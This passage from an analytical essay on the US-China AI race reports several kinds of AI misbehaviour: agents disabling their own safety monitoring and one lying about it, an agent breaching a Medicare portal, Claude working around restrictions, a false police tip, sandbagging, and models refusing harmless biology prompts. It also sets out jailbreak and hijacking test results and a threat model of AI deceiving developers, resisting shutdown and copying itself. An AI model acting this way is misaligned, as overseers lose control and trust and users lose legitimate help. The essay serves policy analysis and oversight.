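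R1-0528 is also an open-weight model, so a determined attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. The same is true of gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. The 94% figure is therefore most relevant to businesses that build products on the unmodified R1-0528, and to criminals without the skill or hardware to run their own version.

### Newer Chinese models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When it used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. The model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of 10 tasks that involved building a working exploit and weren't openly malicious in their wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more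 often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use in its online service, while the American models had the filters ordinary customers get. This is a fair test of what someone can do with a downloaded model, but a less fair comparison of the companies' products.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks either. It completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured only capability, so it doesn't update the earlier 94% figure. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, provides the closest substitute. It compared three Chinese models as agents. Given 194 directly malicious tasks, GLM-5.2 fully refused 72%, Kimi K3 70% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash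 59%. When the malicious instructions were hidden in other material, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each fully refused only 6 of 40 tasks. The comparison included no American frontier model.

Tests that include both countries' models can produce opposite results, depending on what they count. *ELBench* (2026) covers AI for education, and *RefusalBench* covers biology research.

| Test | What it counts | American models | Chinese models |
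|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak | 8% | 94% (R1-0528) |
| *ELBench* | Score for refusing improper requests | 40–50% | 95–100% |
| *ELBench* | Score for withstanding attacks | 90% (Claude), 100% (GPT-5.4) | 40–70% for several models |
| *RefusalBench* | Harmless biology prompts refused | 3% (Grok 4.20) | 91% (Kimi K2.6) |

Chinese models refuse far more in *ELBench*, but they give in more easily when users press them. Some of the extra refusals may reflect Chinese rules on forbidden content, because the test includes topics that are sensitive only in certain regions. In *RefusalBench*, both Grok and Kimi refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, so Kimi's many refusals of harmless ones added little safety.

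Chinese models also differ widely from each other. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language test with 9,415 prompts, Kimi K2.5 refused nearly three times as often as DeepSeek-V3.2 but still gave more unsafe answers (28% against 24%). Models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and MiniMax gave substantially fewer unsafe answers.

The best American models seem to be harder to jailbreak. *ELBench* and CAISI both found this, as did *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), where jailbreaks almost never worked on Claude models. In that test, one version of DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers about 12% of the time even without a jailbreak. But this advantage comes from particular developers' choices, and a country's lead doesn't guarantee that its labs will make them.

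### Misuse and control

Most of these tests assume a user who wants to do harm. They don't measure whether a model stays within its instructions when the user is honest, or whether people can correct or stop it when it doesn't. A model could refuse every request for help making a bioweapon and still switch off its monitoring software to help it finish a task.

Loss of control is harder to test for. Rendall and colleagues point out that developers train models by rewarding the behaviour they want, without learning why a model behaves that way. Frontier models can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes adjust their behaviour. If this becomes more common as models improve, the leading lab will be the first to face a model whose good test results it can't trust.

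Models may rank differently on control than on misuse. *DeepSight* (2026) scored 14 models on nine severe risks and found that none was safest on all of them. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the test for sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test) but worst on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, monitors 15 developers in both countries for risks from hacking, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. When it launched a new version of this monitoring in July 2026, it reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. But a major Chinese think tank with ties to the state ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near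 term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. If Beijing agrees, an American pause may not persuade it to pause too, because in the formal models a follower that doesn't fear disaster keeps racing.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies rather than models. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

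| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
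| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a difference of about one letter grade. But two of the American companies, Anthropic and xAI, are two full grades apart. If xAI built superintelligence first, the United States would have won the race with a company that the reviewers rated below China's Alibaba. They found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. No company in either country scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control.

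The index partly measures openness. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the four lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own controls. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its worries. This may have lowered all the grades, but it doesn't obviously favour either country. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which makes China's best open-weight model.

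The reviewers also criticised American companies for their military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses but had reversed course by 2026. When a reporter pressed Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use crossed none of Anthropic's red lines because a person made the final decision. But if Anthropic can't find out how the military uses its model, it has limited control over the consequences.

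The American advantage is clearest in published procedures, but these are weak in absolute terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on how well they identify risks. OpenAI came first with 32%, and the median was 16%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached only 47%.

Chinese labs were further behind. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese labs acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that made safety commitments at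 a 2024 summit in Seoul had met them, though compliance among signatories from other countries was patchy too.

This may be changing. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute told Z.ai to publish a full safety framework. In November, staff from Z.ai and Concordia AI published one for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The document will matter less than whether Z.ai delays a release because of it, and the same is true of American companies' frameworks.

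### Mythos Preview: two months well spent

The best example of an American company using a lead for safety is Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. The model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser. It could also write working exploits for them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. In April 2026 Anthropic released it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By Anthropic's account, Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public.

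Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales. The lead over China made this worthwhile. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as good at hacking as Anthropic's June model. So defenders had more than six months to fix their software before anyone could download a model that capable. If a Chinese lab had published one in May, most of that benefit would have been lost.

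This is good evidence that a lead can be useful. It's weaker evidence that Anthropic will slow down, because the company held back a release but continued its research, and by June it had built a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. Most of the extra time also went into protecting other people's software from attackers, which doesn't solve the problem of controlling a more powerful model.

### Fewer promises to stop

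Several American companies had promised to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Such a promise commits a company to give up its lead when safety requires it. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did.

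By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that each could verify. No company promised to go first, and nobody had defined what would trigger or end a pause.

Under these conditions, as in Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown, the time for safety would come from the agreement, not from a company's own lead.

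Anthropic did go first in a small way in November, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But the delay was voluntary, and Anthropic no longer has a commitment to stop, so it could choose differently next time.

### Faster research and the October disclosures

Earlier that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that they were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

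At double the speed, three months of testing has to cover as much new capability as six months did before. The same models might speed up safety research too, but the finding is no reason to assume that it keeps pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Protecting the lead this way may be sensible, but it reduced what outsiders could check about safety.

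In October, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents that were failures of control rather than misuse:

- By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).
- In one case an agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).
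- Two other OpenAI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).
- Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that US government agencies run. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.
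- In July one Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

The direct harm seems to have been small, and Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But the incidents involved the two highest-graded companies in the index, and most happened while the United States was months ahead of China. If a lab needs two months to detect and report a false police tip, a three-month delay may not be enough to find and fix a subtler fault.

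These cases can't show whether American models misbehave more than Chinese ones. The public knows about them largely because the companies investigated and published them, and a lab that does neither looks safer than it is.

On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision on pauses. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

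Anthropic argues that building a lead responsibly gives it more influence over safety in China and elsewhere. Amodei also rejects stopping alone because he fears an authoritarian state would get there first. This is a coherent reason to stay at the frontier, but it would justify staying there at almost any level of risk unless Anthropic says at what point it would stop. The statement is also compatible with Anthropic's first place in the index, since it ranked first with only a C+.

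### How domestic rivals use up a national lead

A company with a six-month lead can take three months to fix a fault and still be three months ahead. If its lead is only three months, the same fix uses up the whole lead, and fixing the next fault will put it behind.

The company also has to consider its nearest American competitor. The table shows how far ahead it would be after the same three-month delay if nobody else waited.

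| Lead over China | Lead over nearest American rival | Left over China | Left over American rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | None | None |
| 12 months | 1 month | 9 months | 2 months behind |

In the last row, the United States has the lead that Anthropic hopes for, but the company still loses its place by being careful. Something close to this happened in the spring, when OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hacking challenges and Mythos Preview solved 66%. On rewriting software in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Mythos Preview 80%. Mythos Preview was well ahead only at building exploits (57% against 41%). Anthropic may have lost more by delaying because GPT-5.5 was available, but the delay still had a purpose, since building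 exploits was the ability that worried Anthropic most.

A national lead therefore mainly allows for delays that all American labs take together. Such delays require either an agreement among the companies or action by the government, which briefly held up two of them in June and July. Even a joint delay of three months could use up a third of the current US lead over China by the largest estimate, or exceed the entire lead by the smallest.

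### Winning the race and losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build superintelligence carries three dangers. The United States could be overtaken, perhaps because spies make any advantage short-lived. The race could start a war, partly because a weaker state that is losing ground might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. People could also lose control of the AI, which neither country can prevent by winning the race.

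They argue that developers may give a system the wrong goals, or train it in a way that gives it goals they never intended. Whatever those goals are, more power and a better chance of survival would help the system achieve them. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to deceive its developers and resist being switched off. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to keep it running. They also argue that a race makes this more likely, because it leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

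The likelihood of this is still very uncertain. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would seek power by 2043. That survey came before the 2026 incidents, which show models breaking rules to finish tasks but don't show them trying to take over.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that people lose control of the first superintelligence, whoever builds it. If a bigger lead raises the American chance of building it from 60% to 90%, the United States is more likely to control it, but the chance that nobody does is still 10%. To reduce that risk, the leader must use the time its lead gives it to make the system safer. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to do so by "cashing in" part of its lead, but Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

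They would rather countries shared their safety findings. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have harmed Americans too. Sharing a method for controlling superintelligence would protect Americans in a similar way. This proposal is compatible with an American lead, which might even help if the leading labs found the method first and gave it away.

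### Compared with what?

The strongest reply is Anthropic's warning that a close race would leave even less room for caution. Rendall and colleagues' argument that competition erodes safety applies with more force when the competitors are close, and most of the formal models support this. A lead is worth having if it reduces the risk of losing control, even if it doesn't remove it.

The reply works if the alternative to an American lead is a close race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, because they fear that an American bid for a big lead would start the race. Suppose the risk of losing control is 5% with a clear American lead, 15% in a close race and 8% if neither country races. If a bid for a clear lead succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a close race, the risk is 10%, which is lower than in a close race but higher than with no race. The bid would have to succeed at least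 70% of the time to be as safe as no race.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but several observations would help to decide between the two sides:

- **How long labs hold back finished models.** If the American lead grows to 12 months and labs start to wait six months instead of two, Anthropic is right about what a lead does. If they still wait two, the lead is buying something other than safety. Outside evaluators with access to the labs could record the dates.
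- **Which competitor is close when a lab cuts testing short.** If it is usually American, a longer lead over China won't help much.
- **What Chinese labs do when American ones slow down.** If they also slow down, or adopt frameworks like Z.ai's and follow them, Rendall and colleagues have the better case. If they use the time to catch up, Anthropic does.
- **Whether extra time works.** Models that labs held back for longer should cause fewer incidents after release.

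The record so far fits the reply in one respect. By Raschka's count, the lag of leading Chinese models at release has roughly halved since January 2025, and American companies weakened their pledges to pause during the same period. But those companies were also competing intensely with each other throughout, which could have led them to weaken the pledges without any Chinese progress. Anthropic's six-week delay may help a little to distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic loses customers to OpenAI in those weeks while Moonshot gets no closer, that would suggest that domestic competition is what discourages caution.

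## What leads have won in negotiation: the nuclear monopoly and the AI talks of 2026

A country that won't use its lead to slow down might still use it to bargain, and Bessent believes the United States is already doing this with China. The closest precedent is from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That was a much bigger advantage than a lead of a few months in AI, and American officials tried to use it to bring atomic technology under international control.

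### Four years with the only bomb

Washington wanted political concessions from the Soviet Union, above all representative governments in Eastern Europe. It also wanted a system that would keep anyone else from building an atomic bomb. James Byrnes, Harry Truman's secretary of state, expected the bomb to make Moscow easier to deal with. But when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Molotov made no concessions on Romania or Bulgaria, and the conference ended without an agreement.

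| Dispute | What Washington wanted | What the Soviet Union did |
|---|---|---|
| Romania and Bulgaria, 1945–47 | Representative governments | Promised to add a few opposition ministers, then backed communist takeovers |
| Northern Iran, 1946 | Withdrawal of Soviet troops | Withdrew in May, after Iran promised it an oil concession |
| Turkish Straits, 1946 | No Soviet bases | Stopped pressing its demand for a share in defending the straits |
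| Atomic energy, 1946 | International ownership and inspection | Refused |
| West Berlin, 1948–49 | An end to the blockade | Kept the blockade going for 11 months, then lifted it |

The Soviet Union eventually did what Washington wanted in three of these five disputes, but it is hard to attribute this to the bomb. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have never found one. During the Berlin blockade, the United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade after an airlift had kept the city supplied through the winter.

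The bomb may still have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the supply planes. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concludes that the American monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because Stalin feared that concessions would look like weakness.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946, a group led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the idea to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that punishment for violators should be certain and that no great power should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only once the new system was working.

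Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay.

Each order left one side exposed if the deal collapsed halfway. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners and hold up its own bomb project while the Americans still had an arsenal. The United States would have disarmed under Gromyko's plan with no way of knowing whether the Soviet project had stopped. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States "should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that month, while the talks were still going on.

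On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan couldn't work without Soviet consent, so in practice it had failed.

A more generous American offer would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to let foreign inspectors travel freely around the Soviet Union. He also had good reason to wait because, as in Fearon's bargaining model, a country that expects to catch up soon gains little by accepting permanent terms while it is weak.

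American officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

### Two studies of nuclear bargaining

The nuclear monopoly is only one case. In 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of many more cases, and they reached opposite conclusions.

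In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear states have more success with compellent threats, which demand that a country change what it is doing, for example by giving up territory. A deterrent threat demands only that a country not start something. They examined 210 military threats from 1918 to 2001, allowing for differences in military strength and in what was at stake. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met all the demands without the threatening state having to use much force.

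In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig looked at 20 crises between nuclear states to see whether the state with more warheads was more likely to achieve its basic aims. He split each crisis into pairs of opponents and recorded each pair once from each side, which gave him 52 observations.

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | States with and without nuclear weapons | The larger and smaller arsenal in each pair |
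| Cases | 210 threats | 52 observations from 20 crises |
| Success rate with the advantage | 20% | 54% |
| Success rate without it | 32% | About 15% |
| Conclusion | Nuclear weapons don't help to compel | Superiority helps a state to win |

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that threats work best when the threatening state could simply take what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition well, since they destroy territory instead of capturing it, and using them would do enormous political and military damage to the state that made the threat. Kroenig treats a crisis as a contest in risk-taking. The state with more warheads expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can let the danger rise further before backing down.

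The two results conflict less than they seem to. A nuclear arsenal might not make threats against non-nuclear countries more effective on average, even if a larger arsenal helps when two nuclear states face each other. The studies also define success differently. In Kroenig's data, a state that only wanted to preserve the status quo can achieve its basic aims without anyone giving in to a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann would not count that as compellence.

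Kroenig's result also depends on fewer events than its 52 observations suggest, because a crisis with several nuclear states on one side is counted several times even though those states' outcomes are closely linked. In both studies, states choose which confrontations to enter. If a country gives in quietly because its opponent is much stronger, there may be no threat or crisis to count. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this and found the same result, but such corrections rest on assumptions about confrontations that never happened.

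### How far the comparison with AI holds

Kroenig's question is closer to the situation in AI, because the United States and China both have advanced models and the American ones are better. If his result carried over, an American lead would help the United States in a crisis. But he measures superiority in warheads, which a country can count and which don't go out of date in three months. His explanation also depends on the stronger side suffering less if things went wrong, and an American lead doesn't protect Americans from an AI that nobody can control.

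Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning suggests that AI could be a better tool of coercion than the bomb. A government stands to lose much less by launching a cyberattack than a nuclear strike, and it can cut off a rival's access to chips or models without killing anyone. AI also gives the leading country something to offer. The United States had almost nothing to give Stalin in 1946 except bombs and the knowledge of how to make them, but it can sell China chips one shipment at a time and stop if China breaks its word.

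However, China already has nuclear weapons, which limit what anyone can force it to do. And unlike the Soviet Union, which had no bomb in 1946, a country whose best AI is a few months behind can already do most of what the leader can, so it has less reason to make concessions to close the gap.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China began official AI talks before Trump returned to office. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

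The talks resumed at Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The two delegations discussed guardrails and planned a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, as The Daily Signal reported on 14 May. Bessent told CNBC the same day that the discussions were possible "because we are in the lead", a remark quoted in Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026).

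Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first formal dialogue on AI in September, according to 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). They held it during a round of trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would also go through the trade channel, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

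Xi's visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side. The two are nearly identical, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Beijing called it AI, and the White House promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing said "in November".

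Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. People involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short and that the two countries would take up specifics in November. Its article, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed questions they would need to settle:

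- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each country must report, and how quickly;
- what happens if one of them fails to report.

On 10 November, Bessent described the American agenda to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and keeping them under human control, and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

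On 16 November, just before the next summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement that day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" circles and called for joint governance of AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

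Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In the official Chinese account, republished in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi also urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks, and Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

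The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese account had not mentioned this agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it first as covering "any military decisions" and then as a ban on autonomy in "major military actions". The difference matters a great deal for drones that choose their own targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

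### Did the November dialogue take place?

It is not clear that the US-China AI talks due in November 2026 took place. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they were still pending on 17 November, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. A week later, after the leaders had met, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the talks only as due that month, in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

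There seems to be no public record of a separate session, such as a date, a list of participants or a joint statement. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the White House may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised "exchange". The understanding on military decisions is the only new AI result announced from November, and so far Bessent's account is the only source for it.

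Abiri points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would be a small step in that direction, but it wouldn't require developers to use those methods or to hold back a model that fails.

### What each side gave

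AI was a small part of these summits. The table lists the published terms on AI alongside the trade and security terms. The purchase terms come from Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), and most of the others come from ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

| Subject | What the United States gave | What China gave |
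|---|---|---|
| AI risks | Dialogue and incident channel | The same |
| Military AI (by Bessent's account) | Human involvement in decisions | The same |
| Military crises | Promise to sign a memorandum on communication | The same |
| Tariffs | Proposed cuts on about $30 billion of imports | The same |
| Trade truce | Two more months | The same |
| Purchases over two years | None announced | 25 million tons of soybeans, 10 million tons of coal |
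| Fentanyl | None announced | Export controls on two more ingredients |
| Rare earths | None announced | Continued work on American complaints about supply |
| AI chips | H200 sales already allowed; tighter limits on others | None announced |

China conceded more on trade and drugs, but there is no sign that AI was the reason. It had agreed to buy American farm products in earlier trade deals that had nothing to do with models or chips. The AI terms are symmetrical, and neither side gave up much. No published term requires either country to delay a model, limit its computing power or admit inspectors.

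The bargaining model predicts that a stronger country will get better terms. In the AI talks, the United States got the same terms as China. That may be because it didn't ask for better ones. Trump's negotiators wanted a channel and an exchange of information, which are useful to both sides only if both take part.

### Was it the lead?

Bessent's claim has some force. If American models can find weaknesses in Chinese networks that Chinese models can't, Beijing has good reason to want contact with the people who control them. Xi has also been asking for more coordination than Trump wants to give, as one would expect of the country that is behind.

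But Bessent gave another explanation in the same interview, saying the purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China and the United States both have banks, hospitals and power grids that criminals could attack. Both would fear such attacks even if their AI capabilities were equal, and perhaps more if criminals could download either country's best models. The timing fits both explanations, because Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview a month before the Beijing summit demonstrated both the American lead and the danger of misuse.

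Of the explanations for the talks, trade best fits how the governments organised them. The same officials negotiated tariffs and AI, and they held the first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks. Xi wanted to extend the tariff truce, and Trump wanted Chinese purchases and rare earths. Adding an AI dialogue to such a package requires little of either leader and lets both announce progress on something other than trade.

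China had also supported talks on AI governance for years before the 2026 talks. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and the next month China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China may have hoped to gain influence over the rules, especially among poorer countries, and the United States was ahead in AI throughout these years, so these efforts don't rule out Bessent's explanation.

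Washington has its own reasons for wanting talks. Former American officials argued in July that talks give the United States insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China presumably hopes to learn something too.

The talks became more frequent while the gap that Raschka measured was shrinking. If the lead were the main cause, one might expect China to become more interested in talks as it fell further behind. This is only weak evidence against Bessent's claim, because other things changed too, including the trade war and what AI can do.

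Bessent also said that the discussions wouldn't be happening if China were as far ahead as the United States is. That could be true for a reason he didn't give. If the country that is ahead is usually the one that resists limits, a leading China might have refused to talk while the United States asked for safeguards. In that case, the 2026 talks happened because Trump was willing to join them despite the American lead.

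### Why a leader may refuse limits

Truman refused to give up his atomic bombs until he could be sure that nobody else would build one. Trump has less to lose from an AI agreement but has also been reluctant. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that in September he cited American leadership as a reason not to add guardrails, while Xi called for them during the same visit. Two months later, in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules.

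A limit on AI development can preserve the leader's advantage or erase it, depending on its form. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop at the level that American models have reached today, and China is four months behind. After about four months, China reaches the limit too and the American lead is gone. If they instead agree to halve their pace of improvement, and both comply, the gap in ability stays the same. A leader should therefore prefer a slower pace, which is roughly what Amodei proposes, to a fixed ceiling. The follower has the opposite preference, so the two could agree that AI is dangerous and still reject each other's plan.

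The history of arms control after 1949 doesn't settle whether a lead makes agreement harder. In 1963 the United States had more than six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the two countries agreed, along with Britain, to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. But the United States and the Soviet Union didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The 1972 agreement even left the Soviet Union with more land-based missiles than the United States. The United States gave up little in the test ban, because it could go on testing underground and keep its advantage. The two countries agreed to the missile limits when neither could expect to gain much of a lead by building more.

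AI talks could follow the same path. The United States might accept limits that don't threaten its lead, such as an incident channel or a rule on nuclear launch decisions, and resist those that would restrict its labs most. The limits it resists would also matter most for safety if the leading country develops the most dangerous systems first.

An American president can change his mind, and a large lead might make a cautious president more willing to offer restraint. But that restraint would depend more on the president's view of the danger than on the lead.

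### Rare earths and Nvidia chips

China showed in 2025 that a country behind in AI can still have leverage. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, among other things. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Shipments fell quickly, and in May a shortage forced Ford to stop making SUVs in Chicago for a week.

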